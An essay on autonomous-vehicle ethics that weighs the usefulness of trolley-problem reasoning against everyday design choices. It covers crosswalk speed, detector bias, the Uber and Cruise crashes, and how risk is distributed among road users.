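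This test gives the expected answers in the familiar cases. A trolley that passed through the man on the side track would still miss the five, but one that passed through the man from the footbridge would kill them. If the AV passed through the motorcyclist, he would still skid into the crowd, so ramming him counts as using him as a means. Developers could subtract many points whenever the test gives that result. The test is cruder than Kamm's principle, but a network could learn from it.

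The penalty would seldom affect what the car does, though. In the tunnel case, swerving saves the pedestrian, and the passenger's death contributes nothing to that, so the penalty does not apply. The same is true of most choices between staying in lane and swerving. The team would also face the problem Basl and Behrends raised of deciding how many of these rare scenes to include, since including them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. The simple distinction between causing and allowing a death is therefore more useful to an engineer than the refined principle in Keeling's example.

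### Experiments with pairs of cases

Rob Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks that Keeling's defence is sound but understated. Keeling argues that trolley cases can be relevant despite their differences from real crashes. Lawlor replies that the method depends on those differences. He compares a trolley case to a laboratory experiment, in which a scientist changes one thing and keeps the rest constant. When judgments about two cases differ, a philosopher's explanation of the difference has to hold in further cases too. Critics who complain that a trolley case leaves out features of real traffic wrongly assume that it is meant to reproduce a crash.

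Lawlor uses the method himself. In one of his cases, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs clear of the approaching car's lane. Five follow more slowly and are still in the lane when it is too late for the car to stop. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve one way and hit the runner, or swerve the other way and hit the person on the pavement. Lawlor compares this with a trolley that is heading for five people and could turn onto either of two side tracks, each with one person on it.

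Someone who would turn the trolley has no reason to rule out either track, yet hitting the person on the pavement seems clearly worse than hitting the first runner. Lawlor explains that pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are safe spaces, which a car may not enter if it would harm the people there, even to save more lives. He extends the idea to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the first runner and the car's own passenger. He concludes that an AV should brake and stay in its lane unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk.

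An alternative explanation is that the five brought the danger on themselves. Lawlor gives this some weight but does not want cars to rely on it, partly because a car could not tell whether a person had stepped into the road or been blown there by a gust of wind. Here he goes beyond Keeling, because a criterion of rightness can depend on facts that no car could detect, while Lawlor chooses his principle partly because a car could follow it. He therefore uses trolley cases to reach something close to an instruction for a car.

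His claim that only critics treat trolley cases as models whose verdicts apply directly to real driving is not quite true. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data uses answers to imagined dilemmas to decide real ones, and the critics' complaints apply to it.

Lawlor's rule is also stricter than his cases justify. He imagines a truck heading for a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, each passenger has a 36% chance of dying, which means 1.8 expected deaths. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying. Lawlor would still not let the car swerve. He argues that a surgeon may not perform a procedure with a 1% risk of death on an unwilling patient to save five others, and that anyone who treats the car differently must explain why. Kamm's principle suggests an explanation. The surgeon uses the patient to save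 the five, whereas the car would save its passengers just as well if the pavement were empty.

### Whether the intuitions deserve trust

Keeling and Lawlor both rely on people's judgments about particular cases. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Peter Königs (2022) doubts that those judgments are good evidence. He describes the trolley problem as a paradox made up of three beliefs that each seem true but cannot all be true: turning the trolley is permissible, pushing the man is wrong, and the two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.

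An optimistic solution provides a principle that matches people's judgments and is plausible in its own right. Königs agrees with Keeling that such a principle would probably apply to AVs too. People could also test other proposals for AVs against the judgments that the principle vindicated. But Königs rejects the simpler approach of copying the verdict from a trolley case that matches a crash, because a real crash almost always involves further considerations, such as risk and legal responsibility.

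Königs does not expect anyone to find an optimistic solution, because decades of proposals have faced counterexamples and some of the judgments look arbitrary. Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing the man off the footbridge but accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. His death is the means of saving the five in both versions, so Kamm's principle forbids both, contrary to what most people think. Königs cannot see how the difference between a push and a switch could matter morally.

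He therefore prefers the pessimistic solution of no longer trusting these judgments. Since AV dilemmas are so similar, he would also discount judgments about them, including the Moral Machine's results. He thinks people should start instead from more general convictions, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, and that people travelling by car must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians.

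Königs considers the objection that general convictions only summarise judgments about cases. He replies that, if so, they summarise judgments about a great many situations, few of which involve sacrificing one person for others. This reply is fair, but his pessimism may still go too far. Greene's finding shows only that some judgments respond to something irrelevant. The failure to find a single principle might also mean that several things matter and combine in complicated ways.

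His argument does weaken the motorcyclist case, which relies on the kind of judgment he distrusts. Someone can still defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm on general grounds, but Königs notes that ethicists disagree about it. The argument affects Lawlor less because his reasons for safe spaces do not depend on his cases. If cars never swerve onto the pavement to save others, people can protect themselves by staying there, and they have more reason to be careful.

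### Three disputes about the comparison

Nyholm sorts the wider debate into three disputes, one of which is whether comparing AV crashes with the trolley problem is itself objectionable. Nassim JafariNaimi argues that the comparison reduces ethics to numbers. Allen Wood makes a similar complaint about trolley cases in general. He approves of the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a case in which a single lifeboat can reach either one person or five. She refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The equivalent question for an AV would be why the car was going too fast to stop. But Nyholm points out that Foot, Thomson and Kamm used trolley cases to argue that numbers are not all that matters.

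Another dispute is about whether real crashes resemble the cases closely enough, and Nyholm discusses Keeling's ideal gas under this heading. The remaining dispute is about whether the academic literature on trolley cases has dealt with the wrong topics. Kamm herself notes that the people on the tracks are equally innocent, whereas in traffic some people are to blame for the danger. In 1996 she imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers must decide whether it may run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital, but she now sees important differences between that example and real AVs. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White think the early papers by Foot and Thomson do help, because they show how to distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not.

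Nyholm recommends using trolley cases as one method among several, and doesn't mind if some ethicists ignore them while others study them. Few people in the debate would object to that, but it doesn't settle how much weight the method deserves. None of his three disputes is about design frameworks. He discusses Himmelreich's doubts about control and call for a political solution, but not Himmelreich's objection about design.

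### Whether a principle can help to choose a framework

Keeling has a good answer to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant to AVs. If the cases show that killing differs morally from letting die, developers need to know that, whichever framework they use. But this does not answer Himmelreich's narrower charge that the cases do not help people choose between frameworks. A criterion of rightness applies to acts however they are produced, so it can apply to a car whose behavior is learned. For the same reason, it gives no direct reason to prefer one framework. The penalties in the motorcyclist example, for instance, would work equally well in a cost function.

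A criterion can still affect the choice indirectly. The utilitarian with a friend in hospital relies on gratitude because, by her own standard, it leads to better results than calculating. A city could compare frameworks in the same way. Suppose it accepts Lawlor's principle, uses it to decide which outcomes to count, and has two cars tested in 10,000 simulated emergencies. If a purely learned car drives onto an occupied pavement 30 times, and a car with an added written check does so twice, the city has a reason to prefer the mixed design. It could not have learned which car does better from the principle alone.

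Some philosophers will object to counting violations in this way, because they think that a person may not break a moral constraint even to prevent others from breaking it more often. But the same manufacturer would be responsible for the violations under either design. It is like Foot's tram driver, who can only limit how many people he injures.

Lawlor's reasons for safe spaces also favour written rules. People can rely on the pavement only if they know how cars will treat it, and a published rule would give them more assurance than a record of past behaviour. This is a reason to prefer a framework of written rules, but it comes from Lawlor's argument about predictability, not from anyone's verdict on a crash.

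If Königs is right, the trolley literature also gives developers a reason not to train cars on people's answers to dilemmas, because the cars would learn judgments that respond to irrelevant details. Developers should state general principles instead. That favours top-down design in the ethical sense, since the standards would come from a theory. The argument doesn't count against training a planner on recordings of ordinary driving, or on rewards that follow from the stated principles.

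Lawlor's method could also test the choice of framework. The rule-based car and the learned car that crash alike differ only in design, so if people judge them differently, the design must be the reason. But the reasons for preferring one car concern what happens after the crash, such as whether anyone can explain it, and a standard trolley case ends before then. A philosopher can extend the case to include the aftermath, but would then be comparing ways of building a car and would not need to settle whom either car should have hit.

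## Design choices a trolley case leaves out: everyday driving, perception and failure

A trolley case begins when a crash is certain and ends at the impact. Before it begins, developers have decided how fast the car approaches a crosswalk, what its software classifies as a person and what the car does after hitting something. These decisions put some people at more risk and others at less, even if the car never faces a dilemma.

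### Two seconds at a crosswalk

Suppose an AV approaches a crosswalk where a hedge hides part of the pavement and nobody is in sight. Himmelreich calls ordinary traffic like this a mundane situation, and gives two reasons why it raises ethical questions for designers that drivers seldom have to consider. The first is the challenge of specificity: people judge by feel how much to slow down, but an AV's software must set an exact speed. The second is the challenge of scale, since a manufacturer's choice becomes a policy for every car with the same software at every crosswalk, whereas one reasonable driver's habits make little difference overall.

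These invented figures show how the effects of slowing at crosswalks add up across a fleet. A driver who passes 20 crosswalks a day and slows by 2 seconds at each loses about 4 hours a year. If slowing prevents one collision per billion passes, she would have to drive for about 137,000 years to prevent one on average. Few people would think she faces a moral decision. But a fleet that passes 10 million crosswalks a day makes 3.65 billion passes a year. If all its cars slow by 2 seconds at each crosswalk, they prevent about 3.7 collisions a year and delay their passengers by a total of about 2 million hours.

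That is about 556,000 hours, or 63 years, of delay per collision prevented. The total is comparable to a lifetime, and the collision might not be fatal, but each passenger loses only 2 seconds at a time, while a pedestrian could die. Someone who thinks small losses add up may decide that the cars should not slow. Someone who thinks no number of 2-second delays can outweigh a death will want them to slow, but must then explain why they should not slow enough to cause 10-second delays.

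Designers can do better than one rule for all crosswalks. Suppose 5% of passes are at crosswalks with a poor view, and slowing there accounts for half of the collisions prevented.

| Policy | Collisions prevented a year | Hours of delay a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow at every crosswalk | 3.65 | 2,028,000 |
| Slow only where the view is poor | 1.83 | 101,000 |

The selective policy prevents ten times as many collisions per hour of delay, but it allows nearly two collisions a year that the other policy would prevent. It also needs criteria for what counts as a poor view. The designers of a rule-based car would have to write these criteria, while a learned planner might learn them from examples if enough of the examples include hedges.

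A trolley case would not help to choose between these policies. The choice is difficult because a pedestrian almost never steps out. A trolley version of the crosswalk would stipulate that one certainly will, in which case the car should obviously slow.

The law can also influence the choice. Himmelreich notes that in the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants lose. A manufacturer therefore has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas. If it valued an hour of delay at $10, preventing one collision in the example would cost about $5.6 million. Slowing down would save it money where a collision costs it $8 million on average, but not where one costs $3 million. Himmelreich does not claim that any manufacturer has acted on this incentive. If one did, pedestrians in poorer districts would be at greater risk and would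 have no way of knowing it.

### Copying drivers, correcting them and letting passengers choose

If a vehicle learns from human drivers, nobody has to state how much to slow, which seems to solve the problem of specificity, but the vehicle could also learn to yield to some people less than others, as human drivers do. Himmelreich cites studies that found discrimination by age, race and income, as well as differences between regions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer than white pedestrians, and other studies in which drivers yielded more often to people who smiled.

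Imitation learning would treat such behaviour as correct. If the recorded driver passed a waiting Black pedestrian, the training program would penalise the network for stopping. The network could learn the pattern without a label for race. If developers used the recordings without checking whom the drivers had stopped for, the car could make some people wait longer even though nobody had decided that it should.

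Another weakness of copying human drivers is that recordings of today's streets contain little about how to respond if pedestrians change their behavior around AVs. Pedestrians may learn that AVs reliably stop, and may then start stepping out in front of them, which they would not risk with a human driver.

A car can also treat people differently on purpose. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts its safety margin to the pedestrian's age, multiplying it by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for people over 65. In 60 test cases for each age group, conflicts with children fell from 10 with a uniform margin to 4 with the wider one, and conflicts with older people fell from 11 to 5. The rate of false negatives, in which the system failed to register a danger, stayed at 3 in 40 for both groups, and a wider margin cannot protect someone the system has missed.

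Most people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted a car to ignore age when choosing whom to kill. They could, without contradiction, still approve of the wider margin at the crosswalk, because it kills nobody and delays passengers only a little. A designer who made the car ignore age at the crosswalk too would remove a protection that the same people might welcome.

Designers can also leave part of the trade-off to passengers. Himmelreich raises the possibility of personal settings, perhaps for a fee, that would let someone late for a meeting travel faster. Suppose the fleet offers a "hurry" style that skips the 2-second slowing, and passengers use it for 10% of passes. They save about 200,000 hours a year, and the fleet has one more collision roughly every three years. The added risk falls on pedestrians, who have no setting to adjust. A company could avoid this by letting passengers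 choose only settings that affect themselves, such as how gently the car takes corners.

Designers still have to make such choices if they require the car to obey the law. According to a post on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, students in 2007 drove at exactly the 55 mph limit on a motorway around Atlanta where traffic typically moved at 75 mph or more. A long queue formed behind them, and some drivers used the hard shoulder to get past. Another question in the post is whether passengers should be able to override a car that has waited ten minutes at a red light.

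Millar's proposal that owners choose their car's accident algorithm raised the question of who should control a car's settings. Those settings could include driving style, which would affect pedestrians at every crosswalk, while an accident setting would matter only in a rare crash.

### Detecting the people a case takes for granted

The Moral Machine labelled its characters, so every player knew that the figure in the road was a boy. A car has to work this out from sensor data. Hölzer distinguishes three sources of unequal treatment when it does:

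- **Sensors.** Children are harder to detect because they are smaller. Better equipment can reduce this disadvantage but may not remove it.
- **Data.** A training set may contain too few people from some groups. Developers have to label those groups before they can check or correct the balance.
- **Algorithms.** Developers decide how much rare cases count in training and how to measure success. If they report only one overall score, it can hide poor results for a small group.

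Hölzer uses "discrimination" only for wrongful unequal treatment, including cases that arise from neglecting a foreseeable risk. He wants policymakers to decide how much inequality is acceptable, since engineers cannot eliminate all of it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors widely used in research. They labelled the pedestrians in 8,311 street images as adults or children and counted how many of each the detectors missed. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view.

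| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight detectors | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Average by day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average by night | 37.72% | 63.20% |
| PRNet, one of the least accurate | 44.69% | 61.25% |
| Faster RCNN, one of the most accurate | 5.24% | 26.06% |

Better detectors missed fewer adults and fewer children, but the benefit was unequal. PRNet missed children about 1.4 times as often as adults, and Faster RCNN about five times as often. An engineer who looked only at the overall miss rate would rightly prefer Faster RCNN but might never notice that its ratio was higher.

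At night, the detectors also missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. The results for skin tone changed between versions of the study. Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* reported from the first version that the detectors were 7.52% better at detecting light-skinned people. In the revised version, they were on average 0.44 percentage points better at detecting dark-skinned people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

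*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images containing 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors missed more pedestrians who were side-on to the camera, as people crossing the road usually are. They also had more trouble when a pedestrian's legs were hidden than when the head or upper body was. A pedestrian stepping out between two parked cars is therefore harder to detect for both reasons, since the cars hide their legs.

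Their results also depended on the minimum confidence score that developers set for a detection to count as a pedestrian. With no minimum, a detector called ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians, compared with 44% at a minimum of 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. A lower minimum finds more people but also lets in more false detections, and a car that acts on those will brake for things like shadows. Raising the minimum therefore shifts risk from passengers and the drivers behind them to people in the road.

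These studies tested research software on single images. A robotaxi combines cameras with lidar and radar and has many chances to detect the same person, so a 44% miss rate does not mean it would miss 44% of the children in its path. The studies do show that a good average can hide a large gap, which gives regulators a reason to ask companies for results by age and lighting.

Moral Machine players strongly preferred to spare the young. A company could build that preference into its planner and still sell a car that puts children at greater risk if its detector misses children more often than adults, since the planner cannot avoid a child who has not been detected. Someone who had learned from dilemmas that children's lives matter at least as much as adults' would have good reason to object to this gap in detection, but would first have to know about it.

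### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 110 metres away. The software predicted an object's path from the class it had assigned to the object and the object's previous positions. Whenever the class changed, it stopped using those positions, so it often treated a reclassified object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to observe the movement, and it never classified Herzberg as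 a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
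| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the car plans to slow gradually |

Once the software recognised an emergency, it was designed to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If the collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

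Uber told the NTSB that it had delayed braking because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The worry had some basis, as its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The delay made needless hard braking less likely, which benefited the people in and behind the car but put anyone in front of it at greater risk.

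The car could have stopped in time if the software had tracked Herzberg well enough to predict her path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle. She was then about 50 metres away. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking only at a limited rate. Within both limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

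These gaps left the operator as the main safeguard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

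No trolley case would have exposed the tracking problem, because the person describing the case already knows that a woman is crossing the road. But a similar case would have shown how heavily Uber's rule against hard braking relied on a person to brake instead. Suppose a car will certainly hit a woman and can do so at either 39 mph or 25 mph, with nobody else at risk. The car should obviously slow to 25 mph. This example fixes the outcomes in advance, as a trolley case does, though it isn't quite a trolley case because no one else's interests conflict with hers.

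Because people had written the rule that delayed braking, investigators could find it and learn why it was there. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune, the company said the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than 4 seconds before the impact.

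Companies still have to decide when a person in the car may take over. On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in London while turning out of a queue of traffic. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* that many people online took a photograph of the scene as proof that driverless cars are dangerous. Waymo told him that one of its specialists had been driving manually, and he understood that the car had driven itself until the specialist took control in stationary traffic. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards. This account relies on the company, but if it is right, the specialist in London did too much, whereas the person in the driver's seat in Tempe did too little, and in both cases the risk fell on someone outside the car.

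### San Francisco, October 2023

The other crash began at a crosswalk in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, to reconstruct what happened next.

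After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

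Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down, or take other action necessary for safety, when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A mixed design could include this rule as a written check that keeps the car from accelerating towards an occupied crosswalk, however high the learned model's confidence. The check would usually delay the car by a second or two and would help only when something unexpected happened, much like the 2-second slowing in the invented fleet.

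She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.5 metres in front of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have prevented the collision, but the car sent its first braking command about half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because the software detected a problem with the car's movement, though it did not identify a person as the cause. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 30 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

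Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. It also wrongly recorded that the side of the car had hit her, and it was wrong about the car's location.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over by themselves after some collisions. The industry calls the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", although, as Koopman notes, the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over keeps a robotaxi from blocking the traffic behind it. Cruise's cars had drawn intense criticism for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. Clearing the lane quickly helped other drivers but endangered anyone who might be under the car.

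Cruise also employed remote staff who could have caught the mistake. They connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. If the software had waited for their approval, they would have had a chance to stop the car from moving. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this even if it holds up traffic.

Cruise's designers needed a rule for a car that has hit something and cannot identify it. Staying still until somebody has looked is a sensible rule, and people can arrive at it without comparing the value of any two lives. A philosopher's case that described a woman trapped beneath the car would remove the uncertainty, and it would be obvious whether the car should drive on.

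Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The recall notice described a defect that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

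### A vehicle with nobody inside

The tunnel case assumes that the vehicle carries a passenger who could die. Nuro, a Californian company, developed a small delivery vehicle with no seats. If such a vehicle has to choose between a pedestrian and the tunnel wall, it can hit the wall and destroy its cargo without killing anyone. Its designers also don't need to compromise between protecting people inside and people outside, so they can make the front soft and the vehicle narrow and light.

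Designing a delivery vehicle to carry no passengers is the clearest example of a design choice that removes a dilemma instead of answering it. The passenger is a given in the tunnel case, although thinking about the case might well lead an engineer to ask whether the trip needs one. This solution works only for transporting goods, and the vehicle may still have to choose between two pedestrians, or between a pedestrian and the occupants of another car.

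It would not prevent a crash like the one in San Francisco either. The Cruise robotaxi was empty, so it had no passenger to protect at the pedestrian's expense. She was injured because the software had lost track of her.

Empty vehicles can also add to traffic. The post in Communications of the ACM cites an example from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in which people avoid paying for parking by having their cars drive up and down the street until they are ready to leave. This is convenient for the owners but bad for everyone else. Limiting how long a car may drive without passengers would discourage this, but deliveries would need an exception.

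### Whether dilemmas have crowded out these questions

Defenders of trolley cases can accept all of this. Keeling and Lawlor don't claim that trolley cases show how to track a bicycle or when to pull over. A book on medical ethics is no worse for leaving out how to sterilise a scalpel. But this defence is weaker if attention to dilemmas has kept people from working on what the cases leave out.

The post in Communications of the ACM claims that trolley cases have displaced other questions about autonomous vehicles, and that talk of trolleys is "sucking the oxygen out of the room". It lists many neglected questions but gives no evidence that dilemmas caused the neglect. Hölzer says that the current literature on AV ethics concentrates on crashes with unavoidable harm, though he also names two collections with a wider scope. This shows that the literature is lopsided, but not that trolley cases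 displaced other work, because a philosopher who writes about the tunnel case might otherwise have written about something unrelated to cars.

There is little sign that trolley cases have displaced other problems in engineering. The review by Dong and colleagues covers ten areas in which AVs still have problems, including perception, path planning, road infrastructure and public policy. The trolley problem is one of three challenges in the area of ethics, alongside accountability and aligning a car's values with people's. The structure of one review is only a rough measure of what engineers work on.

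Li and colleagues and Khoshkdahan and colleagues both say that fairness in pedestrian detection is neglected. They may be right, but neither team attributes the neglect to trolley cases. Li and colleagues note that most research on testing software for fairness has used tabular data, for tasks such as predicting credit risk, and has seldom looked at images. That focus on tabular data is a more likely reason for the neglect than the popularity of the Moral Machine.

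The crashes also have more ordinary explanations. The NTSB attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture, and Fortune reported that the company's self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan. Koopman blames weak technical design and poor organisation at Cruise.

Displacement is more plausible among journalists and legislators, who have limited time for the subject and may spend it on the most dramatic example. Researchers could check by comparing public hearings on AVs from before and after the Moral Machine became famous, measuring the time spent on unavoidable crashes and the time spent on detection, braking and what a car does after a collision. If time on unavoidable crashes grew while time on the other topics shrank, critics would have evidence of displacement, which they currently lack.

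## Spreading risk among road users

Slowing at a crosswalk changes the chance that a pedestrian will be hurt, usually by very little. In a trolley case, the outcome of each option is certain, and several critics think this makes it a poor model for such everyday choices.

### Known outcomes and likely ones

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes how uncertain a car's information is. The car might estimate a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Whether it should change lanes depends on these figures and on how bad each possible collision would be. The car also has more options than a trolley case allows. In the tunnel, it could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and the person in the road might move far enough to survive.

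Nyholm and Smids put the objection more strongly in the same year. In a passage Keeling quotes, they call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Others had already made this objection to trolley cases in general. Nyholm cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson as one such critic. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argued in 2012 that philosophers absorbed in trolley cases had neglected ordinary activities that impose small risks on many people.

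The difference matters only if it can change what someone should do, and *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) gives an example in which it might. A utilitarian prefers one certain death to two. It is less clear whether she should prefer a one-in-two chance that one person dies or a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.5 against about 0.67, but the second has a better chance that nobody dies. Two people who agree about every trolley case could therefore still disagree about this one.

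### Keeling's formula

Keeling replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car assigns a probability to each situation it might be in. For each action, it multiplies the value of the outcome in each situation by that situation's probability, then adds the results. It chooses the action with the highest total, known as the expected utility.

The cost-function planner beside the parked vans did the same sum with costs instead of values, so it looked for the lowest total.

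Keeling thinks trolley cases can help settle questions that the probabilities do not, such as how bad hitting the pedestrian should count as, and whether killing her should count as worse than letting her die. He thinks there is no point in calculating expected utility until somebody has settled what utility is. He gives a similar answer to critics who say that trolley cases ignore who caused the danger, or what a manufacturer owes its passengers. These things may matter too, but they do not make the difference between killing and letting die less important.

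This answers the claim that uncertainty makes trolley cases irrelevant, but trolley cases supply only some of the values the formula needs. A verdict on Foot's tram shows that five deaths are worse than one, but not how many seconds of delay are as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of a death, and a car needs that figure on every street. Keeling also accepts that risk raises the further problem of how to combine the values of different possible outcomes. Krügel and Uhl's example is an instance of that problem.

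Goodall suggests that a life should count for much more as death becomes more likely. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.4 million to prevent one expected death. Officials use such figures to choose between safety improvements, but nobody would use them to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and paying $9.4 million does not entitle anyone to kill a person. If Goodall is right, trolley cases show how much a death matters when it is certain, while designers mostly need to know how much it matters when its probability is two in a million. Keeling could still reply that the same features matter in both cases.

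### Where to drive in a lane

In this literature, risk usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose an AV has a cyclist on one side and oncoming lorries on the other. It can keep to the centre of its lane or drive nearer to the cyclist. The table gives invented figures for one such pass. Probabilities are in chances per million, and severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst).

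| | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Nearer the cyclist | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1.7 |

A designer who wants the lowest total risk moves the car towards the cyclist. One who wants to protect whoever is worst off keeps it central, because the highest individual risk is then 1.0 instead of 1.5. An engineer can't avoid taking sides by simply minimising collisions, because that also means moving towards the cyclist, which cuts the chance of a collision from six in a million to four.

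Designers could also give the cyclist's risk extra weight. Moving over adds 0.5 to her risk and takes 0.6 from the passenger's, so the car should stay central if her risk counts more than 1.2 times as much as his. One reason to give it that weight is that the passenger benefits from the journey and she does not.

The example becomes a trolley case if both collisions are certain. A car that must injure either the cyclist at 0.5 or its own passenger at 0.2 should presumably injure the passenger. But this does not determine where the car should drive, because the two positions differ in how often each collision happens.

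Goodall describes a Google patent on a version of this manoeuvre, in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer. Goodall objects that this transfers risk from one group to another without anyone's consent.

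Another Google patent shows how much the severity assigned to each outcome matters. A car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and must decide whether to move into the left lane to see better. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds a penalty of 1. All the possible collisions together add 6.5. If the car plans to turn right at the light, the inconvenience of being in the wrong lane adds 50. With these severities, being in the wrong lane for a turn 2,000 times is as bad as hitting one pedestrian. Goodall cautions that the figures are only examples and that a real car might not use them, but somebody has to choose such numbers for any system of this kind.

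### Bull bars and the whole fleet

A bull bar is a rigid frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle in a collision but injures pedestrians more severely. Streetsblog's *Outlawed Abroad, Killer "Bull Bars" Are the Hot Fashion Accessory* (2018) describes American police departments fitting them to patrol cars although other countries had banned them.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare small design choices in an AV to fitting a bull bar. If enough drivers fit bull bars, more pedestrians die, even though no driver chooses to kill anybody and most bull bars never touch a pedestrian. A government can see the extra deaths in the statistics and ban bull bars. Lane position works in the same way. If a fleet passes cyclists ten million times a year under the conditions in the table, keeping to the centre leads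 to about 20 collisions with cyclists and 40 with lorries. Driving nearer the cyclists leads to about 30 and 10, so a company could truthfully advertise a third fewer crashes while its vehicles hit 50% more cyclists.

Rahwan uses the same point to defend trolley cases. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, he calls the trolley problem "an abstraction to capture the presence of trade-offs", and gives lane position and aggressive overtaking as examples. His defence has some merit, because a fleet's designers can't tell which cyclists it will hit, but they can be fairly sure that it will hit some, and their choice affects how many. The harm is close to certain for groups of road users, though very unlikely for each person.

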